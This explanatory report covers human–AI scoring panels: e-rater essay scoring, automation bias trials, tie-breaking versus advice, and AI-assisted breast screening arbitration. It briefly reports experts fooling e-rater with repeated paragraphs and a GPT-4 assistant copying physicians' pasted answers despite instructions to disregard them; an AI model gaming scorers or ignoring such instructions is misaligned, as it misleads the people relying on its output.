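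The strictness was meant to keep scores fair between groups. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts AES NLP* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) compared e-rater with human readers on the two GRE tasks, in which test takers argue a position on an issue or criticise someone else's argument. For most groups the average scores were almost the same. But e-rater scored test takers in mainland China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did on the issue task, and African American test takers up to 0.18 standard deviations lower on the argument task. At a half-point threshold, no group's final scores differed enough to cause concern.

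One explanation for the first gap is that coaching schools in mainland China teach students to memorise long passages of correct but generic English. Human readers mark these down as off topic, while e-rater gives them high marks for grammar. Test takers in Taiwan, who share the language, showed no such gap on the issue task. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, point to a more general difference. Human readers seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A reader can cap the score of an essay that ignores the question, but in a weighted sum good grammar can make up for almost any other weakness.

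When a program is used to check human scores, bias in the program mostly adds the cost of extra human readings. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* describes a test in which researchers deliberately biased e-rater, as if it had learned from weaker writers. The need for further human readings rose by 5 to 8%, but the final scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than before, probably because more essays had a second reader. A check can still fail if the person and the program make the same mistake, because their agreement means that nobody looks again.

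### Should the AI's score count?

The case for letting e-rater's score count is that a check throws information away. If a reader gives a 4, it makes no difference whether e-rater gave 3.6 or 4.4. Wendler and Bridgeman include a study of 5,950 people who took the writing test twice. The researchers used the human scores from one sitting as the standard, and tested how often different ways of scoring the other sitting came within half a point of it:

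| Scoring method for each essay | Within half a point |
|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% |
| One person, checked by e-rater | 75.5% |
| Two people | 76.6% |
| One person averaged with e-rater | 77.7% |

The check gave most of the benefit of a second reader, but averaging with e-rater did slightly better than two human readers. This result is stronger evidence than agreement between two raters of the same essay, because the standard came from different essays written on another day.

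Averaging, however, lets e-rater's biases into the results. In one sample of issue essays from mainland China, human scores averaged 3.29 and e-rater's averaged 3.74, so a simple average would have raised the group's scores by about 0.2 points. Averaging also gives writers a reason to fool the program. When ETS invited writing experts to trick an early version into scoring essays too high, they succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, and one of the best methods was repeating the same paragraphs several times. ETS later added filters that send such essays to people. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, describes a newer weakness. E-rater gives AI-generated essays higher scores than people do, because the language is polished even where the reasoning is thin. Each of these gaps would bring in another reader if e-rater were used as a check, but raises the score if the results are averaged without a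 threshold.

Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, compared six ways of computing the score and argued for replacing the check with a combination of human and machine scores. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) is consistent with such a combination. It states that the evaluation of each essay includes a score from e-rater, but gives no threshold or formula. PrepScholar, a test-preparation company, describes a mixed rule: ETS averages the human and e-rater scores if they closely agree, and otherwise brings in a second person and averages the two human scores. ETS's guide does not confirm this. The rule would make sense, because it uses e-rater's information when the gap is small and excludes its score when the gap is large.

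Since September 2023 the test has had one essay instead of two, so a single reader's mistake now has more effect on the result. According to ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, analysts use software to look for text that resembles other essays, which should catch some memorised passages.

### Which disagreements are worth a person's time?

The gap between two scores can exceed a threshold because of how a judge uses the scale, not only because the right score is in doubt. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) compares e-rater with GPT-4, an older language model, on GRE essays. GPT-4's median score was one point higher than the human score when the human score was 1, 2 or 3, and one point lower when it was 6. With a half-point threshold, at least half of those essays would have gone to a second reader,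 largely because GPT-4 avoided the ends of the scale. Adjusting GPT-4's scores before applying the threshold would avoid many of those second readings.

In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general rule for what they call human dispatching. An AI first scores several aspects of a case, such as the clarity and originality of a paper. The organisation can ask a person about only a few of these aspects. A formula fitted to past cases then combines all the scores to predict the overall judgement.

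Suppose past proposals had these scores:

| | Person's score for clarity | AI's score for clarity | Person's score for originality | AI's score for originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Second proposal | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Third proposal | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The AI's and the person's scores always differ by two points for clarity and never by more than one for originality. But anyone who knows these records can subtract two from the AI's clarity score to get the person's exactly, so asking a person about clarity adds no information. The AI gives every proposal the same originality score, so that score doesn't help predict the person's.

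In the simplest version of the method, the value of asking about one aspect is:

(effect of the aspect on the overall score)² × (variance in people's scores that the AI's scores do not explain)

The second factor is zero for clarity and 0.67 (the variance of 3, 4 and 5) for originality. If each point of originality changes the overall score by half a point, asking about it reduces the average squared error of the prediction by 0.5² × 0.67, or about 0.17. A person's view of the bibliography may be impossible to predict, but it isn't worth asking for if it doesn't affect the decision.

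Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided reviewing into ten aspects. Asking people about only three of them predicted the average reviewer score almost as well as asking about all ten; the average error differed by 0.013 points. Rules that picked the aspects with the largest disagreement, or the most important aspects regardless of what the AI already captured, did substantially worse.

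Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract scores for each aspect from existing reviews, so no reviewer answered three questions instead of ten. They acknowledge that this probably makes the errors look smaller than they would be in practice. The method also selected the same aspects for every paper, so the results support giving people a fixed list of questions more than they support choosing different questions for each paper.

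The same reasoning applies to whole cases. Suppose a funder's cutoff is 4.2. A reviewer gives one proposal a 6 and the AI gives it a 4.5. For a second proposal, the reviewer gives a 4.5 and the AI a 3.9. If proposals go to another reader when the two scores differ by at least one point, only the first will go. But the reviewer and the AI would both fund the first proposal, and they disagree only about whether to fund the second.

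In the scan example, suppose again that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so a biopsy is justified when the chance of a tumour is above 10%. When the first reader and the AI agree, a second reader with the same accuracy as the first could not change the decision. Even if the second reader saw a tumour on a scan that the other two had cleared, the chance of a tumour would rise to only about 2%.

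The AI and the person disagree on 188 scans. Only the AI flagged a tumour on 99 of them, and 18% of those have one. Only the person flagged a tumour on the other 89, and 9% of those have one. If readers are short of time, they should start with second readings of the scans that only the person flagged, even though fewer of them have tumours. These readings find tumours the hospital would have missed. The hospital would already send the scans that only the AI flagged for a biopsy, so a second reading there mainly avoids false alarms and occasionally cancels a biopsy that was needed. If a miss counts as nine false alarms, each second reading saves the equivalent of 0.56 false alarms on the scans that only the person flagged, compared with 0.41 on those that only the AI flagged.

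These calculations assume that the next person knows as much as the first. In the grant example, C's score is three points below the AI's, which is enough to call for another rater under almost any threshold. But if that rater is another general reviewer who has never dealt with the registry, a second 5 won't help the funder judge whether the registry will release the records, and the funder would learn more by asking the registry.

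## Should people see the AI's answer before they give their own?

The tie-breaking rule requires that the first person has not seen the AI's answer. Most working systems do show people the AI's answer, either before or after they give their own. For example, a doctor may open a scan and find the AI's diagnosis next to it, or may record a diagnosis first, then see the AI's and have the chance to revise. In a third arrangement, the doctor never sees the AI's answer, and a rule combines the two diagnoses.

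### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or opinion one sees. A reviewer who sees a score of 5 and then marks the proposal down for its faults will usually end up nearer 5 than a reviewer who hasn't seen a score. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* defines automation bias as the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation.

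In an experiment described in the review, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they also include the help people got from correct ones.

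Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations, while the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

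Reviewers who did not know each physician's group gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the whole loss in reasoning scores came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

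A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians. The six recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1 this time, and three again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the ratings averaged three other language models' assessments, so these physicians had extra evidence as well as a warning. The other models may also catch planted errors more easily than mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, which they are more likely to share.

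Advice affects people's confidence as well as their answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 18 percentage points, depending on the stakes, while raising their confidence by 36 to 46 points on a 100-point scale. A panel that weights its members by confidence, using weights learned from people who had no advice, would trust these answers far too much. Its members would also say "I don't know" less often, and that answer is a useful sign that a case needs another opinion.

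### Does it help to answer first?

If seeing the AI's advice early distorts people's judgement, they could give their own answer first. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, asked physicians to think aloud while they made diagnoses. Some saw the AI's advice along with the clinical information, some saw it after making a first diagnosis, and some had no advice. Physicians without advice were the least accurate, and those who made a first diagnosis before seeing it were the most accurate. They studied the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

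A later trial, by contrast, gives some support for showing the AI's answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with the physician's and commented on the differences. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after revising their answers. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the physicians' final scores could easily be chance, since the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, with a margin of error from about 1 to 16 points.

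People mostly benefit from being swayed by an AI that is better than they are. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper on two laboratory experiments with teams, supports this explanation. Teams made better predictions when they got the advice early, because they adopted it more readily. But early advice also made them work less at understanding the problem together, and it worsened their predictions when the algorithm was poor. Everett and colleagues' result fits this explanation because their AI was strong. Yin and colleagues' result suggests that answering first can also help people judge advice better, whatever its average quality.

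Answering first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews had the most influence when people saw them before the reviews. When the summary came afterwards, many people did not revise their opinion at all.

The AI can also anchor on the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first and pasted the answers in, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the AI to disregard the physician's answers. A physician may then take the AI's agreement for a second opinion when the AI is partly repeating the physician's own answers. A simple precaution is to run the AI on the case alone and keep its answer hidden until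 the physician has finished.

Seeing the evidence before the AI's answer may not teach people to judge better on their own. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without an AI answer. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and if anything slightly worse.

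### When everyone on a panel sees the same advice

Advice that helps each member of a panel can still harm the panel, because everyone who follows it makes the same mistakes. Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, describe this with the opinion-leader model from voting theory, in which a leader influences the voters but has no vote. The AI is the leader, and it announces its answer after the people have formed their own views. Each person then copies the AI's answer with probability π and otherwise keeps their own view, and the most common answer wins. The model assumes that the AI's errors and the people's original errors are all independent.

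Take three people who are each right 80% of the time, with π = 0.5. If the AI is right, a person ends up right by copying it (0.5) or by keeping a correct view (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). That adds up to 0.9, and the majority is then right 97.2% of the time. If the AI is wrong, a person can only end up right by keeping a correct view, which has probability 0.4, and the majority is right just 35.2% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the panel's accuracy is:

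0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.352 = 0.910

The advice has raised the panel's accuracy from 89.6% to 91.0%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 84.8%, the same as for the three people who learned from one textbook. The AI has to be correct about 87.7% of the time for the panel to do as well with the advice as without it.

| AI's accuracy | Each person after advice | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
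|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80.0% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 84.8% | 85.3% |
| 85% | 82.5% | 87.9% | 88.9% |
| 90% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 96.2% |

An AI that is right 85% of the time is more accurate than anyone on the panel. Seeing its answer first makes each member more accurate but makes the majority vote less accurate. The loss is greater for larger panels, because independent errors cancel out better in a large group, while errors copied from the AI do not. On a nine-person panel, the AI would have to be right 97.4% of the time for the majority vote to be as accurate as it is without the AI's advice.

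Even where seeing the AI's answer helps, the panel could do better by combining that answer with human judgements made without it. With the AI that is right 90% of the time, a panel of three people does best when each person copies the AI a little over a third of the time, which makes the panel right 91.1% of the time. If the same people never see the AI's answer and the panel combines all four judgements with log-odds weights, it is right 94.4% of the time.

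Karge and colleagues also prove a minimum accuracy for panels of this kind. The proof requires that people still favour the right answer when the AI backs a wrong one. If people alone are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, π must be below 0.375. Above that, each person is more likely to be wrong than right when the AI is wrong, so adding people makes the group less accurate in those cases. In their example, 50 people choose between three answers, the AI is right 80% of the time and π is only 0.05. The advice raises the guaranteed minimum from 78.9% to 82.7%. The group's real accuracy may be well above either figure, so the higher minimum doesn't prove that the advice helps.

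In the model, people copy the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. This is an important simplification, because real people try to tell the difference.

### Advice compared with a tie-breaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people manage this by comparing the tie-breaking rule with one person who sees the AI's advice. It uses ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Four of the datasets are medical, two on skin cancer and two on growths found during colonoscopies. In the others, people tried to spot deepfakes, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, judge whether beer and book reviews were favourable, or predict whether offenders would be rearrested.

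The tie-breaking rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a margin of error from 3.7 to 5.3. In four of the individual datasets, the margin of error included zero.

The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table applies the average rates in the study to 1,000 cases:

| | Cases | Right decisions with advice | Right decisions with a tie-breaker |
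|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right and the person wrong | 210 | 71 (34%) | 149 (71%) |
| The AI is wrong and the person right | 130 | 104 (80%) | 61 (47%) |
| All disagreements | 340 | 175 | 210 |

Advised people usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. When the AI was right, tie-breakers sided with it twice as often as advised people switched to its answer. Tie-breakers also sided with the AI in 53% of the cases where it was wrong, probably because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. The tie-breaking rule still did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements.

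People of every ability did better under the rule. In the datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, the weakest third gained 8.0 points compared with judging with advice, the middle third 3.2 and the strongest third 1.9. These gains depended heavily on the tie-breaker's ability. They rose to 17, 9.7 and 5.6 points with a tie-breaker from the strongest third, but with one from the weakest third, all three groups did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every scan and use its senior doctors only to settle disagreements.

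### Can people tell good advice from bad?

Berger and colleagues explain these results with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Correct advice is the signal. The hit rate H is the share of correct opposing advice that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate F is the share of incorrect opposing advice that the person accepts. If h is the person's accuracy and m the AI's, and people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, then:

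accuracy with advice = hm + h(1−m)(1−F) + (1−h)mH

The theory splits the two rates into two separate qualities. With z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), they are:

discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination measures how well a person tells correct advice from incorrect advice. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Response bias is positive for someone who tends to reject advice and negative for someone who tends to accept it.

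The average advised person accepted 34% of good advice (the hit rate) and 20% of bad advice (the false alarm rate). This gives a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, meaning that people could barely tell good advice from bad and tended to reject both. Berger and colleagues attribute the poor results of advice to both weaknesses.

A rough calculation from the same averages suggests that advised people's reluctance to side with the AI mattered more than their slightly weaker discrimination. If we treat tie-breaking as accepting or rejecting advice, tie-breakers accepted 71% of correct advice and 53% of incorrect advice, which gives a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. They were hardly better than advised people at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones, but they agreed with the AI more often. An advised person with a d′ of 0.43 who was as willing as a tie-breaker to side with the AI would accept about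 70% of correct advice and 54% of incorrect advice, and would do nearly as well as a tie-breaker.

For a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the average rates give an accuracy of 84.5% with advice and 88.5% with a tie-breaker, both below the 90% from always following the AI. The tie-breaker formula gave 92.8%, but it assumed that people's errors were independent. To reach 92.8% with advice, even a person with the ideal willingness to accept it would need a d′ of about 1.5, more than three times the average that Berger and colleagues' figures imply.

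### Explaining the advice

Explaining an AI's answers might help people spot its mistakes. Berger and colleagues tested this with another 16 sets of results, covering 50,000 judgements, in which people saw some form of explanation. The tie-breaking rule did better in 11 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three.

Those 11 wins are weaker evidence than they seem. In three of them, people saw highlighted words or similar examples without the AI's verdict, so they had no real advice to follow. In seven, all on beer and book reviews, the margin of error was wide enough to include no difference. The last is the skin cancer study, where explanations gave dermatologists no improvement over plain advice and the tie-breaking rule was about 3 points more accurate.

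Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) show in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that extra detail can make people follow an AI's advice more without helping them judge whether it is right. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate judgements from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two judgements agreed. People followed the advice more when they could see that the judgements agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing that the judgements disagreed did not change people's decisions. Written explanations did improve accuracy, but again by making people follow the AI more, which helped because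 the AI was usually right.

### Where advice is the better choice

The three comparisons that the tie-breaking rule lost all came from the hotel reviews. People working alone spotted fakes 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. A tie-breaker who is guessing adds nothing, so people did better when they saw the AI's verdict and mostly followed it. The signal detection model predicts that advice also works better when people are much more accurate than the AI, if they are sceptical of it and can recognise the few cases where it is right and they are wrong. The model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

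Advice may also be better when an organisation most wants to prevent the AI's mistakes. In the table of 1,000 cases, 69 wrong AI answers get through with the tie-breaker, compared with 26 with the advised person. The tie-breaker avoids 78 of the people's own errors but lets through 43 more of the AI's. Advice is therefore safer if an AI error is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a human one.

A tie-breaker also requires more human work, because the rule needed a second person in 20 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In nine of the ten datasets, each extra correct decision took about 7 to 22 second opinions. For the beer reviews, where the two methods were almost equally accurate, it took more than 100. The comparisons were between one advised person and an average of 1.2 to 1.5 unadvised people. Berger and colleagues did not test how well advised people would do with the same amount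 of extra help, for example if a second advised person looked at every case where the first rejected the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues paired up existing answers, as in the earlier tests of the rule, so nobody broke a tie in person. In six of the ten datasets, people had judged the case before they saw the AI's answer, which may partly explain why they accepted so little of its correct advice. People who see the AI's answer first would probably accept more of its advice, both good and bad. Most of the AIs were also much weaker than current ones, with an average accuracy of 77%. As an AI improves, rejecting two thirds of its correct advice does more harm, but so does letting two people outvote it.

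An organisation that prefers to show people the AI's advice can still record their own answers first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, this took about a minute longer per case, though the difference could be due to chance. A hospital that keeps its doctors' first and final answers can calculate how often they accept right and wrong advice, and test whether a vote or a tie-breaker would have done better on its own cases.

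## What happens when doctors arbitrate between an AI and a colleague?

Breast screening programmes usually settle disagreements by arbitration instead of asking a tie-breaker to judge the case afresh. Two readers, mostly radiologists, each examine a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, one or more people review the images and both readers' conclusions, then make the final decision. Some hospitals use arbitration whenever either reader wants a recall, even if both do.

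Breast screening is the largest real-world test of mixed panels. Many programmes already collect two separate judgements on every woman, so an AI can replace one of them without much change to the procedure. Later diagnoses show which women had cancer. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) report in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that Norwegian doctors discussed 7.2% of examinations in 2024, recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.63%. Most of the cases that reach arbitration are therefore false alarms.

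Double reading also misses some cancers. Those found between screenings are called interval cancers, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes them as typically more aggressive. An AI might spot some of them earlier, but this helps only if somebody acts on its alarm.

### Replacing a reader, adding one or sorting the scans

If the AI replaces the second reader, people do half as many readings before arbitration. But they will have more cases to arbitrate if the AI disagrees with people more often than people disagree with each other.

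Adding the AI as a third reader does not reduce the reading workload, because two people still examine every scan. The AI can only add cases for arbitration, so the benefit has to come from cancers that both people missed.

The AI can also sort women's scans before anyone reads them, sending those with a low risk score to one reader and those with a high score to two. When used this way, the AI has no vote in the decision.

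### An AI as the second reader

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of arbitration. The researchers took past mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and removed cases the AI could not read and a few with poor records, which left 45,602 women. In the human arm, they used the two original readers' opinions, and in the AI arm, they replaced the second reader's opinion with the verdict of an AI made by Google.

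Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, then carried out 8,732 new arbitrations. They saw each woman's images, any images from her previous screening, the first reader's notes, and either the second reader's notes or the AI's marks. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader had flagged.

Within 39 months of the screening, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The original screening found 352 of these cancers, 136 were interval cancers, and the next routine screening found 235. The table gives the share of these cancers that each arm flagged. Before arbitration, a case counts as flagged if either reader flagged it.

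| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | One person and the AI, before arbitration | One person and the AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The two people score 100% in the first row by definition, because it contains only cancers that the original readers had found. In the next two rows, the AI arm flagged more than twice as many cancers as the human arm before arbitration, but most of that difference disappeared afterwards. After arbitration, the AI arm detected 49.2% of all cancers and the human arm 48.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI arm would have recalled about 5,300 healthy women without arbitration and about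 1,400 with it. With the AI as second reader, the panel was about as accurate as two people, but not clearly better at finding cancer early.

First readings fell by 50%, or by 46% if two people read the scans the AI could not handle. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the other, which had always arbitrated many more cases.

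How much time this saves depends on how long an arbitration takes. Warren and colleagues assume it takes five times as long as a single reading and estimate an overall saving of 40%, but their counts of readings and arbitrations imply about 34% on that assumption. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and a deliberately generous 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for a discussion. With those figures, the extra arbitrations would use up more than two thirds of the time saved at the first London centre and just under a third at the second.

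Reading scans also takes up only 9% of breast radiologists' working time in Norway, so replacing one of the two readers would save 4.5%, or about 3.3 full-time posts nationwide. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than this would save.

### The cancers that arbitrators dismissed

The arbitrators decided not to recall 93 women with cancer whom the AI had correctly flagged. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening found 52. Comparing these cases with all the cases the AI flagged shows where arbitration went wrong. The approximate figures come from the detection rates that Warren and colleagues report.

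| | Women the AI flagged | Of these, not recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The arbitrators were very good at recognising cancers that earlier readers had also seen. But they dismissed the AI's alarms about cancers diagnosed later just as often as its false alarms, so their review did not help distinguish women with these cancers from healthy women.

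The main weakness of letting people override an AI's alarms is that they may dismiss the most useful ones. An AI adds most to a panel when it notices something that people miss, but people also find those alarms hardest to confirm. Arbitrators who dismiss every alarm they cannot confirm will remove most of the early detections along with most of the false alarms.

However, some of the 93 alarms may have been of little use. Experts had recorded the cancer's position for 84 of the women. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 of them, and the cancer plus at least one other area in 20. Another four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one correctly and missed another. In the remaining 36, it had marked only the wrong place. Further tests on the wrong part of the breast might well have found nothing, so the fall from 32.4% to 8.8% probably overstates how many early diagnoses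 arbitration prevented.

If the two centres had recalled every woman the AI flagged, they would have recalled 93 more women with cancer and 2,307 more healthy women, and the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9.2%. That is 25 healthy women for each additional cancer, or 48 if we count only the cancers that the AI is known to have marked correctly. The arbitrators recalled four healthy women for each one with cancer. Their caution is therefore easy to defend, unless an earlier diagnosis is worth a great many needless recalls.

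### When only the AI raises the alarm

Warren and colleagues' arbitrators knew that their decisions would not affect anyone. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied live decisions in the GEMINI study at a Scottish screening service. All 10,889 women had ordinary double reading, with arbitration where needed, while the AI's results stayed hidden. If the doctors decided against a recall but the AI's result supported one, they saw its marks and reviewed the case again.

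They reviewed 1,345 cases in this way, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that ordinary screening had found. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so the AI's marks led the clinic to reverse some of the arbitrators' decisions.

The doctors spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of these reviews. When they dismissed an alarm, the most common reason (54% of cases) was that the breast looked the same as on earlier images. In another 30%, the marked area looked benign to them. The study did not yet have three years of follow-up, so it can't show how many of the 1,290 women the doctors did not recall had cancer.

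The additional reviews increased the workload by 6% and recalls by 11%. De Vries and colleagues also simulated a combined design, in which a second person would not read a scan if the first reader and the AI both found nothing, and the clinic would still review scans that only the AI flagged. This design would find the same 11 additional cancers with almost no change in recalls. The number of human readings would fall by 31% if one person arbitrated each case, but by only 19% if three did. The simulation assumes that first readers would be just as careful if they knew no colleague would check most of their work.

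*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study in which an AI read the scans of 15,356 women alongside two radiologists, who could not see its results. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a conference where both radiologists and a programme director saw the AI's results. The AI increased the number of cases sent to the conference from 1,403 to 2,264, the number of recalls from 689 to 838, and the number of cancers found from 105 to 115. The conference thus dismissed 712 of the 861 additional cases and found ten cancers among the other 149.

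Lehnen and colleagues estimate that if the AI had replaced one radiologist, 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers would have been found and 1,848 cases would have gone to the conference. This would have kept most of the benefit of the third reader with half the human reading. Human readers still mattered because the AI missed 13 of the cancers. Four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type, whereas all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a lower-risk type.

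The largest of these studies, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. For each examination, radiologists chose whether to use software with an AI "safety net". When they used it, they first read the scan without help. If they judged it clear but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software immediately showed an alert, marked the area and prompted them to reconsider.

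Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which sent those cases to a conference. The clinics recalled 541 of the women and found cancer in 204, though the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts, whereas the GEMINI doctors recalled only 4% of the women whose alarms they reviewed, probably partly because the German AI sent alerts only for examinations it rated highly suspicious. It triggered the safety net in 1.5% of examinations. In the GEMINI study, the AI raised alarms that the doctors had not acted on in 12.4% of examinations.

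After adjustment for differences between the groups, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with the AI. The unadjusted detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the adjustment. More than half of the adjusted increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so.

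### Are doctors harder on an AI than on a colleague?

Doctors might dismiss the AI's early alarms because they distrust AI, or because they can't see the cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested how the source of an opinion affects the next reader. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists saw suspicious areas marked by either another radiologist or an AI, and the researchers decided at random whether to tell them which.

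When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI, mostly because second readers removed more of the AI's false alarms. Telling them whether a person or the AI had made the first reading raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. But the second readers also dismissed 13 correct findings, all of which Sossavi and colleagues attribute to the AI.

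Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because this AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists and the second readers did not reject enough of them. Nearly two fifths of the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so readers may have been more willing than usual to believe an alarm.

Distrust of AI can't fully explain the early cancers lost in London, because arbitrators also dismissed many that people had flagged. In the human arm, they dismissed 59% of the later cancers that either reader had flagged, compared with 75% in the AI arm. The 16-percentage-point gap may reflect distrust, but the AI may also have marked the wrong places, or the cancers may have been harder to see.

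### Sorting the scans in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial used the AI before the radiologists made up their minds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which the AI sorted the scans by risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk score, and all of them could see the areas the AI had marked.

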